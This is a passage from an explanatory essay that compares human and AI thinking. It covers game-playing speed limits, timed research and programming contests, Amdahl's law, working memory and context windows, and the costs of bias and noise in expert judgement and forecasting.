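Allowing too few actions seriously hurt the system's performance, but halving the limit made almost no difference, and raising it made performance worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions may have spent their training refining how they controlled individual units and learned fewer strategies. If so, the training caused the drop in performance, and an agent trained under the normal limit might have improved if it was then allowed to act faster.

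The experiment also varied how often the system could act, not how much it could think before each action. Counting actions is an unreliable way to compare even physical speed. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that mouse accuracy also matters, as does whether the actions occur in combat or elsewhere. A player who clicks the right unit every time needs fewer clicks than one who sometimes misses.

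Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. The AI system OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against the public. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system reacted to new events in 217 milliseconds on average, with a range of 167 to 267. In a laboratory, people take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, and they probably take longer in the middle of a game.

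OpenAI could have made the system react faster. The game runs at 30 frames a second, so a program could in theory respond every 33 milliseconds, but OpenAI Five processed only every fourth frame. This saved computation and brought its reactions closer to human ones. A lead of 33 milliseconds over the laboratory figure could still decide a close fight, though we can't tell from the victory over the champions how often it did. OpenAI Five also had the advantage of receiving all the visible information at every step, while a person had to click around the map to find it.

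Both are historical AI systems, and neither is a language model. They remain useful here because they played extremely well even though their designers deliberately limited their speed.

### Timed contests in research and programming

RE-Bench, a test that the research organisation METR published in 2024, is closer to ordinary work. It has seven machine learning research tasks, such as making code run faster on a GPU. METR gave human experts and AI agents (language models that can write and run programs) the same time and compared their scores.

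With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The longer budgets could be split between several attempts, and only the best attempt counted. The agents could write and test ideas far faster than people, which gave them an early lead, but they gained less from additional time. Speed helped most when the deadline was too short for a person to get properly started.

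The human lead at 32 hours was measured against AI agents from 2024. In July 2025, an OpenAI system came second to Przemysław Dębiak in a ten-hour programming contest, the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest within the usual five hours, one more than the best student team. Since then, AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, so people probably no longer have a general advantage on problems that take a long time.

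None of these contests isolates the effect of speed. An agent may win because it writes quickly, knows more programming techniques or has better ideas. An organiser could isolate speed by running the same model at two speeds under the same deadline, as Strangmüller did with Komodo. The "time horizon", METR's better-known measure since 2025, doesn't isolate speed either. It rates a model by how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has an even chance of completing, and leaves out how long the model takes.

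Studies that time people using AI have mixed results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a 2025 randomised trial in which AI coding agents made experienced developers 19 percent less productive, and other studies that found gains of 35 to 40 percent. The agents wrote code quickly, but a developer also has to explain the task, read the result and fix any mistakes.

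### When thinking is only part of the work

Amdahl's law also applies when only part of a project speeds up. If that part is thinking, then in the formula 1/((1 − f) + f/n), f is the share of the project's time spent thinking and n is how many times as fast the thinking becomes.

Suppose a project takes ten months, half of it thinking and half of it building and testing equipment. A mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast needs less than four hours for the thinking, but the equipment still takes five months. The project finishes about twice as fast:

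1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2

If thinking makes up 90 percent of the project, a mind only 100 times as fast does much better:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

The ten months shrink to just under five weeks, with less than three days spent thinking. Even a much faster mind couldn't achieve a tenfold overall speedup, because the rest of the time isn't spent thinking.

Something similar happens in software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete (which suggests code as the developer types), agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task on their own. With all three, developers recorded 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes to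 the code). They worked on 50 percent more projects but put out only 30 percent more releases (versions packaged for people to use).

The 180 percent increase in commits includes the effect of agents that work on their own, but the 30 percent increase in releases does not. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140 percent, which is the fairer figure to compare with 30 percent, though the gap is still large.

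If 140 percent more commits meant that coding was 2.4 times as fast, and releases came 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law would put coding at about 40 percent of the original work. Even instant coding would then increase releases by only about 65 percent. But commits don't measure speed, since developers may have made more small changes or tackled harder projects. These numbers are therefore only a rough illustration of how a large gain in one stage can produce a much smaller gain overall.

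Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. If the elasticity were zero, the two would be needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, while a high elasticity would mean that more of one could easily make up for less of the other. At 0.25, producing much more code is of limited use without more people to review it.

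Developers in the study chose whether to adopt AI, and matching can't remove every difference between those who did and those who didn't. The study also measures quality only indirectly and leaves out most software that companies write for internal use. The researchers found more new apps in the main app stores, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either many of the new apps were poor, or people hadn't found them yet, a delay that wouldn't depend on how fast anyone writes software.

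### Whether a fast mind can remove the delays

Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a project as fixed, but a fast mind could use its spare time to shrink it. In the example where thinking is 90 percent of the work and becomes 100 times as fast, halving the time spent on everything else would raise the overall speedup from 9.2 to about 17. Making the mind another ten times faster would help much less.

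One way to do this is to reorganise the work. Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to use smaller teams and move people to the later stages, where work now piles up. AI could also take over some of those stages. This works well when the delay comes from tasks that software can do and people are willing to leave to it, but less well when a regulator has to approve the result or customers need a month to try it.

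Berner and colleagues, for example, reorganised OpenAI Five's training to remove most of the delay between play and training without making the games any shorter. A game of Dota 2 could take up to two hours, and at first the machines playing the games sent their data for training only after a game had finished. By then the system had changed so much that the data were often useless or even harmful. The researchers then had the machines send data after about 30 seconds of play.

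Simulation can also help. OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself on thousands of machines, and what it learned carried over to real matches because the practice games used the real game software. OpenAI ran each game at about half its normal speed because it could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work in other two-team contests that computers can simulate in huge numbers. A simulation of the human body would be far less exact, so someone would still have to test its predictions on patients, as Kelly argued.

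Twelve independent experiments that take a month each can run in parallel and finish in a month, given enough equipment. If each one depends on the result of the last, they take a year, and a fast mind can only shorten the pauses between them. Many real projects fall between the two. In a test early in OpenAI Five's training, using about eight times as much data and computing power at each step made learning only about 2.5 times as fast. Berner and colleagues suspect the benefit grows later in training, when the problem becomes harder.

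A fast mind might also need fewer experiments, because it could analyse existing results more thoroughly and choose the next test better. For example, if the existing results contained enough information to rule out eight of the twelve experiments in the dependent series, the series would take four months instead of a year. But if one of the remaining experiments were a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, it would still take five years.

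## Do machines escape the limits of working memory?

People can hold only about four chunks of information in mind at once, so they easily lose their place in an argument, and thinking faster would help little with that. A digital mind might be able to hold far more. How much that would help depends on what the human limit consists of and whether software has a similar one.

### From seven to about four

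In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of chunks it holds, not by the amount of information in them. Part of his evidence came from span tests, which measure the longest list a person can usually repeat in order after hearing it once. People managed about nine binary digits, or about five one-syllable words from a set of 1,000. A binary digit carries 1 bit of information and each of those words about 10, so the information rose from about 9 bits to about 50 while the number of items fell by less than half.

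In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that seven was too high an estimate of working memory's capacity. People in span tests silently repeat the list and group the items, as most of us do with a phone number. Cowan collected experiments that made this difficult, for instance by having people keep saying one word while the list appeared, or by ending the list without warning. In these experiments, most adults held three to five chunks.

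Another method uses coloured squares. N squares appear for a fraction of a second and vanish, and the person then says whether one of them has changed colour. Suppose the person remembers K of the squares. They answer correctly whenever the test involves one of those, which happens K/N of the time, and otherwise they guess. Guessing produces equal rates of hits (changes that they report) and false alarms (reports of a change that didn't happen), so subtracting one from the other leaves only what they remembered:

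K = N × (hit rate − false alarm rate)

With eight squares, a hit rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent, K is 8 × 0.5 = 4.

Some psychologists don't think working memory has a fixed number of places. On one rival account, people can spread their memory over more items but then remember each less precisely. On another, the items remain available but interfere with each other when someone tries to use them. The interference account matters for machines.

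### What practice changes

In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon showed how much a person can learn to pack into a few chunks. They gave a student with an ordinary memory about 230 hours of practice over 20 months, and his digit span rose from 7 to 79. He was a keen runner and turned groups of three or four digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then arranged these groups into larger groups.

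When the researchers gave him consonants instead of digits, his span dropped to about six. So he had learned to file digits in long-term memory under headings he already knew, rather than acquiring a larger store. After an hour's session, he could still recall more than 80 percent of the digits he had heard.

Chase and Herbert Simon had found something similar in chess in 1973. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, a master could put about 16 pieces back in the right places and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly any better than the beginner.

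### Working memory and intelligence

People who do well on tests of working memory also tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In 2005 Phillip Ackerman and colleagues combined many studies and estimated a correlation of 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence, which means that the two measures share about 23 percent of their variation. Michael Kane and colleagues replied in the same year that single tests are too unreliable to show the full relationship. They combined several tests of each ability and found a correlation of 0.72 between working memory and fluid intelligence, which means that the two share about half of their variation.

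If a small working memory directly limits reasoning, enlarging it should make people more intelligent. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that a few weeks of training on a demanding memory task raised fluid intelligence, but later meta-analyses have been less encouraging. Jacky Au and colleagues pooled 20 such studies in 2015 and found a gain of 0.24 standard deviations, or three to four IQ points. A year later Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme analysed 145 comparisons from 87 publications. When the comparison group also did some kind of training, the gain in nonverbal ability was close to zero. People improved at the tasks they had practised and at similar ones, but little at others.

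None of this tells us much about a mind with a far larger store. The correlation comes from people whose capacities mostly lie between three and five chunks, and it can't be safely extended to a mind with room for 400. It may also have a different cause, such as the ability to keep attention on a problem, which would help with both kinds of test. The training studies are even less informative here. If training doesn't enlarge the store, then these studies never tested what a larger one would do. (An upload probably couldn't enlarge its store by practice either, so it would have to edit itself.)

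A 2005 experiment by Graeme Halford and colleagues bears more directly on Bostrom's suggestion that a larger working memory would let a mind grasp complicated relationships at a glance. They asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on the others, so people couldn't consider the variables one at a time. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables people did no better than chance. The graphs stayed in view throughout, so people didn't have to remember the variables, but they still couldn't think about all five together. If a larger working memory helps anywhere, it is probably with problems like this, though a statistician would use a computer to solve them.

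### Why a context window is not a working memory

A language model's context window can hold a million tokens, and nothing in it fades. On simple memory tests, models therefore do much better than people. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten such tests. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model reached 20 without an error. The models were also close to perfect on the other tests, which included memorising a map and recalling a story.

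This test may not measure the same ability in people and models. The people saw each digit briefly and then had to recall it from memory. The models still had the whole list in their context when they answered, so their task was more like copying from a page than remembering.

Wang and colleagues also built a version in which the models could save only four short notes, a limit the researchers took from Cowan, and had to answer from those notes without the original text. This lowered the models' scores to much nearer the human level, but it didn't reproduce the way people forget. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the models with four notes. These models often left off the end of the list.

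Even with the text in its context, a model still has to find the right part and use it. It does this through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, many components called attention heads each give every earlier position a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and take in a weighted mixture of what those positions contain. The model can fail either because the weights favour the wrong item or because the rest of the model misuses the information from the right one.

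### The N-back task

Psychologists often test working memory with the N-back task, the one Jaeggi used for training. A person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Take the series R, K, T, R with N set to 2. The person has to compare the last R with K, so the correct answer is "no match". The first R is a lure, because it matches the last R but is three places back instead of two. People do worse as N rises, and lures are the most common cause of mistakes.

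Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave the n-back task to 15 models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Gong measured sensitivity (d′), the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread, where 0 is chance. The median fell from 2.57 at one back to 0.91 at four back. For a model that favours neither answer, that is a drop from about 90 percent correct to about 68 percent. At two back, the models typically mistook 79 percent of items that matched one place away from the target position for true matches, but only 4 percent of other non-matches.

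The models fail much as people do, although every letter is still in their context. Gong tested two explanations. One is that attention is too imprecise to pick out the right position among its neighbours. The other is that attention picks out the right letter, but information about nearby letters also affects the decision.

He looked first at misses, the cases where a model failed to report a real match. The attention heads most important to the task were focused on the correct letter in 84 percent of misses at two back, and in more than 90 percent at three and four back. This suggests that blurred attention did not cause most of the misses.

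When a model wrongly accepted a lure, by contrast, its attention was usually on the lure. This is weaker evidence against the second explanation than it sounds, because these heads seem to search for earlier appearances of the current letter, and on a lure trial that leads them to the wrong place. To answer correctly, the model then has to use the letter's position. Gong trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and it could tell matches from lures almost perfectly. At two back, it correctly identified 95 percent of the lures the model had wrongly accepted, so the model had the information it needed to reject them but made little use of it in its answers.

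A classifier can find information that plays no part in a model's decisions, so Gong also intervened directly. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised d′ by only about 0.05. He then removed half of the information about the identity of every earlier letter except the correct one. This improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, with a median gain of 0.60, while removing the same amount of information at random had no effect. The largest model's score at three back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than its score at two back without the intervention. The results are strong evidence that interference causes the errors, though the method isn't a practical remedy because someone has to know in advance which letter matters.

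This partly resembles the interference account of human working memory, in which people still have the items in memory but confuse them when using them. In people, behaviour alone can't show whether someone retrieved the wrong letter or misread the right one, and researchers can't remove half of a stored letter from a person's brain to find out.

The models Gong tested are also small and mostly old, including GPT-2 from 2019, and the newest are from 2024. They had to answer at once, without reasoning tokens, so they couldn't write out the last few letters and compare them. The results therefore don't establish a limit for the leading models of 2026. The models Wang and colleagues tested were near perfect up to three back.

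### Doing the wrong task

A model may also score poorly on N-back because it hasn't understood the instructions. An earlier paper by Gong and others concluded that GPT-3.5 could hold about three items, much like a person. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) checked whether models understood the task by making them name the letter they were comparing with the current one. The weakest models named the letter one back almost every time, whatever the instructions said, so they were doing a different task well. Two middling models, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 27B, were right about half the time at two back. Hu and Lewis examined Gemma more closely and found that it started correctly and then slipped into comparing neighbouring letters. Each such mistake in the record made the next more likely.

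The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the correct letter 99 percent of the time at two back and 93 percent at three back. At ten back it was right 57 percent of the time, or 72 percent after seeing worked examples of increasing difficulty. Its accuracy declined gradually, and most people would give up well before ten back.

The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Gong showed his models the correct answers to all earlier letters, which stopped mistakes from building up. He found little sign that they were following the wrong rule, except among small models at four back or more. Misunderstanding the task explains the failures of many weak models, and interference explains the errors that remain when a model is doing the right task. Hu and Lewis's format may also have made the task easier, since writing down the needed letter leaves a model with less to work out internally.

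### Outdated information

Interference matters outside the laboratory because records change. If a patient's notes give a blood pressure of 120, then 128, then 125, a doctor usually wants the last reading. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested models on a larger version of this problem. The models read a stream of updates to 46 quantities and then had to give the latest value of each. With 400 updates per quantity, the stream had 18,400 entries.

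Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values. Accuracy still fell when Wang and Sun kept the text the same length, so length alone wasn't the cause. Larger models lost less accuracy, but models with longer context windows did no better. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values barely helped.

Wang and Sun contrast this with human recall, which worsens as old values accumulate and then levels off. But no one with a four-chunk memory could track 46 quantities unaided. A person would write them on paper, crossing out each old value and writing in the new one. The crossed-out values would no longer interfere, whereas a context window keeps every old value.

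### Long contexts in 2026

The leading models have since become much better at picking one item out of many similar ones. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a very long conversation in which the user makes the same request eight times, and asks it to reproduce a particular reply, such as the third. The other seven replies act as lures. In conversations of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 96.3 percent. At half that length, Astra scored 100 percent.

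Models are better at finding an item in a text than at keeping track of something that changes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on both. In one task, the text describes a series of swaps between cups with balls under them, and the model has to say where the balls end up. Two others involve piles of coins and a list of orders in a market. With 512,000 tokens of input, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost no trouble recalling facts, but on these three tasks they often did no better than simple guessing strategies.

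Each swap is easy, but a single error can make every later result wrong. If a model gets each swap right 99.9 percent of the time, its chance of completing 1,000 swaps without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 5,000 swaps, the chance is less than 1 percent.

The test conditions limited the models, however. Yen and colleagues told them not to rely on code, although a program of a few lines would solve the cup problem exactly. Models that reason before answering had about 16,000 extra tokens for that reasoning, far too few to write out every swap in a text several times that long. One model ran out of space at swap 817. Doubling the allowance to 32,000 tokens didn't help the models the researchers tried it on, but even that would cover only a small part of the list. Yen and colleagues point out that a person could solve all these problems perfectly with enough time, but this assumes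 the person can keep track with a pencil or at least a set of cups.

Other tests give mixed results on how text length affects performance. *GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning about networks described in a long text, found no significant decline for two models between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens, though one of them got fewer than half the answers right at every length tested. *ATLAS* (2026) compared 26 models and found that most declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens and some then dropped sharply. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. According to *General Decision Models* (2026), two recent Chinese models still make the least use of evidence in the middle of a text, even at lengths of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

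When a model works with a long text, the difficulty of the question often matters more than the length of the text. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on the basic tasks but failed badly as the questions became more complicated.

Reasoning tokens usually help. The models in *ATLAS* that used them scored higher at every length. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) had one model count items scattered through a long text and found that reasoning raised its average accuracy at every length, once the researchers had extended its context window. Without that extension, reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. In one case with a 100,000-token text, the model got 22 of 30 answers right without reasoning and 14 with it, mostly because its reasoning continued until it reached the limit.

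### A person with paper and a model with notes

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that rely on notes instead of a long context, much as people at work rely on paper. A model worked until its context reached a set size, usually between 12,000 and 36,000 tokens, then wrote a summary and continued in a fresh context that held only the task and the summary.

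Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well this way as with their full history. Across six sets of long tasks, the change ranged from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 6. Belcak and colleagues then made the models start afresh after every action. The table gives the share of tasks solved in two tests of programming and computer work.

| Test and model | Full history | Fresh start after each action |
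| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 84.3% |

The models did even better on long documents when they could open a file and read the parts they needed. Opus 4.5, whose scores dropped so sharply in *ATLAS*, gained as many as 40 points over taking in everything at once, and lost at most 0.4 points on any test. This may be because less irrelevant text in the context means less interference, but Belcak and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

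Summaries lose information. Belcak and colleagues give the example of a model that is shown a long series of coin tosses and must later report the result of any one of them, such as the 500th. No short summary can hold every result, so they keep a complete record outside the context and let the model search it, as a person would search a filing cabinet.

These results weaken the case for a huge working memory. If a model can do a long programming task while remembering little more than its last summary, then much of the task never needed to be in mind at once. But even in the most extreme version, the context typically grew to 7,000 to 9,000 tokens, or 5,000 to 7,000 words. A person could have that many words in a notebook but could think about only a few chunks of them at a time. The experiment shows that models can manage with much less than a million tokens, but not how they would do with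 as little working memory as a person has.

When both sides can use aids, the comparison also depends on the task. A careful person with a pencil and a model that can run a program both solve the cup problem correctly, but the model is faster. A pencil doesn't help the person much with Halford's graphs, but it completely removes the model's advantage on a digit list.

### Memory that lasts between sessions

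A model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last one. Companies now work around this by letting models keep files. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its context fills up, and can also search its earlier contexts for details it didn't write down. This is close to the complete record that Belcak and colleagues recommend.

Some models use such files better than others. Anthropic had two of its models play Slay the Spire, a card game that takes many attempts to learn, with and without files that lasted from one attempt to the next. The files improved Claude Fable 5's play three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. Anthropic gives only the ratio, so the gains could be large or small. The result suggests that newer models are better at knowing what to write down and when to look it up.

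Long-term memory also lets people fit more information into working memory. The student who learned to recall 79 digits ended up with no more room in his working memory, but he had years of running times in his long-term memory, and each took up the place of a single digit. Notes don't save a model space in this way, because whatever it looks up goes back into its context token by token every time it needs it. Further training can build knowledge into the model itself, but in ordinary use its weights stay fixed, so rereading its notes doesn't change how it reads them the next time.

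## How much do biases cost human judgement?

Laboratory experiments on anchoring show that people make a certain error, but not how much it worsens their judgements at work. One way to estimate this is to compare people with something that lacks the bias, such as a formula. But a formula also lacks noise, the unwanted variation that leads someone to judge the same case differently on different days, and it often has less information than the person. The most useful studies try to separate the effects of bias, noise and differences in information.

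### Experts against simple formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but one of the studies. Many of the formulas just added up a few facts about each person.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formula clearly won in 64, the expert clearly won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. In seven of the eight studies that experts won, they had information that the formula lacked.

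Four years later, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. The gap is modest, and experts did about as well as the formulas in about half of the studies. But experts rarely did better, even though they had years of training and often more information, and a clerk could do the formulas' calculations.

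These comparisons don't show what the experts did wrong. They may have given some clues too much weight, which is a systematic error, or weighed the same clues differently from one case to the next, which is noise.

### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

Researchers can separate the two by building a formula that imitates the expert. They fit it to predict the expert's judgements on many cases, without using the true outcomes. The formula has the expert's usual habits, including any bad ones, but applies them the same way every time.

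To see why this can help, suppose a judgement consists of a regular policy plus a remainder that has nothing to do with the outcome. Then

expert's accuracy = policy's accuracy × √(share of variation due to the policy)

where accuracy means the correlation with the true outcome. If the policy has an accuracy of 0.50 and accounts for 80 percent of the variation in the expert's judgements, the expert's accuracy is 0.50 × √0.8, or about 0.45. The imitation scores the full 0.50. In practice the remainder may also include real insight into unusual cases, which the imitation loses, so it wins only if the noise does more harm than the insight does good.

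Lewis Goldberg tried this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. In 1979 Robyn Dawes compared the results with those of similar studies. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome in three of these studies. The "random weights" formulas weighted the right clues in the right direction, but by random amounts.

| Task | Human judges | Imitation of the judges | Random weights | Formula fitted to outcomes |
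| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The imitation beat the judges in all three tasks. Consistency alone accounted for about 70 percent of the gap between the judges and the fitted formula for grades, but only about a sixth for the psychiatric diagnoses, so most of the shortfall in the diagnoses came from a poor policy. Random weights did about as well as the imitation in two of the tasks and much better in the third, so the judges seem to have known which clues mattered but not how much weight to give each one.

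A poor policy can result from a lack of feedback rather than a cognitive bias in the usual sense. Even clinicians who think clearly have no good way to find the right weights if they rarely learn what happened to their patients.

### Judges deciding bail

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on some of the cases to predict this risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, and tested it on others.

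Judges had released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, letting the algorithm decide reduced crime (in the New York data, mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.8 percent with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime.

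The main difficulty is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge might have jailed someone for threatening behaviour in the courtroom that isn't in the records. The algorithm might then wrongly rank that person as safe, and the data could not reveal the error.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others, although they see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 83 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 73. The researchers start with the lenient judges' 83 and let the algorithm jail the ten it considers riskiest. They know how the remaining 73 behaved, because the lenient judges released them all, and can compare them with the 73 whom the stricter judges released. The algorithm chose better than the stricter judges. Both release the same number of people, so the algorithm's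 advantage can't come from jailing more of them.

This test covers only decisions to jail more people. The simulation behind the 24.8 percent figure also releases some defendants whom judges had jailed, and their behaviour must be estimated from that of similar people who went free. So the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model of what judges would usually decide, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. The model's decisions led to better outcomes than the judges' actual decisions. Judges know more about a defendant than the records show, but when they departed from their usual practice, the results were worse on average. The researchers conclude that judges treat noise as a useful signal. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan likewise describe a justice system in which the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

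Judges also made systematic errors. In a 2019 discussion of the study, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that they gave too much weight to the current charge. They were too lenient with high-risk defendants accused of something minor and too harsh with low-risk defendants accused of something serious. The bail study is good evidence that both kinds of error matter, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

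### Splitting forecasting error into three parts

Forecasting tournaments allow a more exact answer. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for European Union membership. The organisers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

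*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides the errors into three parts and illustrates them with a game. A player estimates the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. With no other knowledge, the right forecast is 25 percent.

When forecasting whether a fair coin will land heads twice in a row, someone who learns the result of the first toss should say 50 percent after heads and 0 after tails. This variation reflects information. A forecaster who knows neither result but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time will say 36 percent instead of 25, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first will also switch between 50 and 0 percent, but this variation is noise because the unrelated toss carries no information about the outcome.

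For real events, the researchers assume that many small signals add up to a total Z\*, and that the event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression Z of that total. Then

bias = average of Z − average of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

The covariance measures how much the two rise and fall together. Nobody observes Z or Z\* directly, so the researchers estimate all three quantities from many forecasts and results.

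The three parts interact, so it is hard to say how much each one contributes to the error. Suppose a forecaster has no information and so much noise that every forecast is either 0 or 100 percent at random. For events that happen half the time, the average Brier score is 0.5. Removing the noise first leaves a constant forecast of 50 percent and a score of 0.25, and perfect information then brings the score to 0. If the forecaster gets the information first, the noise still makes the forecasts random, so the score stays at 0.5 until the noise is removed. Removing the noise therefore lowers the score by 0.25 in one order and 0.5 in the other. Satopää and colleagues average over all orders, which here attributes 0.375 to noise and 0.125 to information.

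### What made the best forecasters better

At the end of each year, the research team picked the top 2 percent of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. A month before the result, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained people working alone on the same questions. The table shows how much each part contributed to this and other improvements, as a percentage of the weaker group's expected error.

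| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained against untrained individuals | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained teams against trained individuals | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

Going by the last row's figures, about 50 percent of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise, 32 percent from lower bias and 17 percent from more information. Satopää and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes more from steady judgement than from unusually clever readings of the news. The bias figure is less certain than the noise figure. The model gives a 90 percent probability that superforecasters were less biased than untrained individuals, and almost 100 percent that they were less noisy.

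"Bias" here means only a general tendency to rate the chance of change too high or too low. Untrained individuals rated it too high. Events that changed the status quo happened just under a fifth of the time, but a forecaster with the estimated bias and no noise would expect them about a third of the time.

Overconfidence is a well-known cognitive bias, but this model counts it as noise. An overconfident forecaster says 95 percent when 80 would be right and 5 percent when 20 would be right. These errors make forecasts more extreme but mostly cancel out in the average. Anchoring on arbitrary numbers would also look like noise if some numbers were too high and others too low. So cognitive biases in the ordinary sense probably explain more than 32 percent of the difference, though we can't tell how much more from the tournament data.

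### What an hour of training achieved

Randomly chosen participants in the forecasting tournament took a course of less than an hour before they started. The course taught them to look at how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for biases such as overconfidence and confirmation bias. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of the tournament's four years.

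That is a large improvement for so little effort. When Satopää and colleagues split it by source for people who worked alone, almost all of it came from lower noise, so it is only weak evidence that the harm from bias is easy to avoid. They suspect that training helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers. For instance, a 95 percent forecast means odds of 19 to 1, while 90 percent means only 9 to 1, a difference that is easy to miss.

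The training may still have reduced one bias, overconfidence. Its designers intended it to, and a fall in overconfidence would appear in the model as a fall in noise. Working in teams reduced bias even in the narrow sense, perhaps because the organisers had told team members to question one another's forecasts.

### AI systems and the best human forecasters

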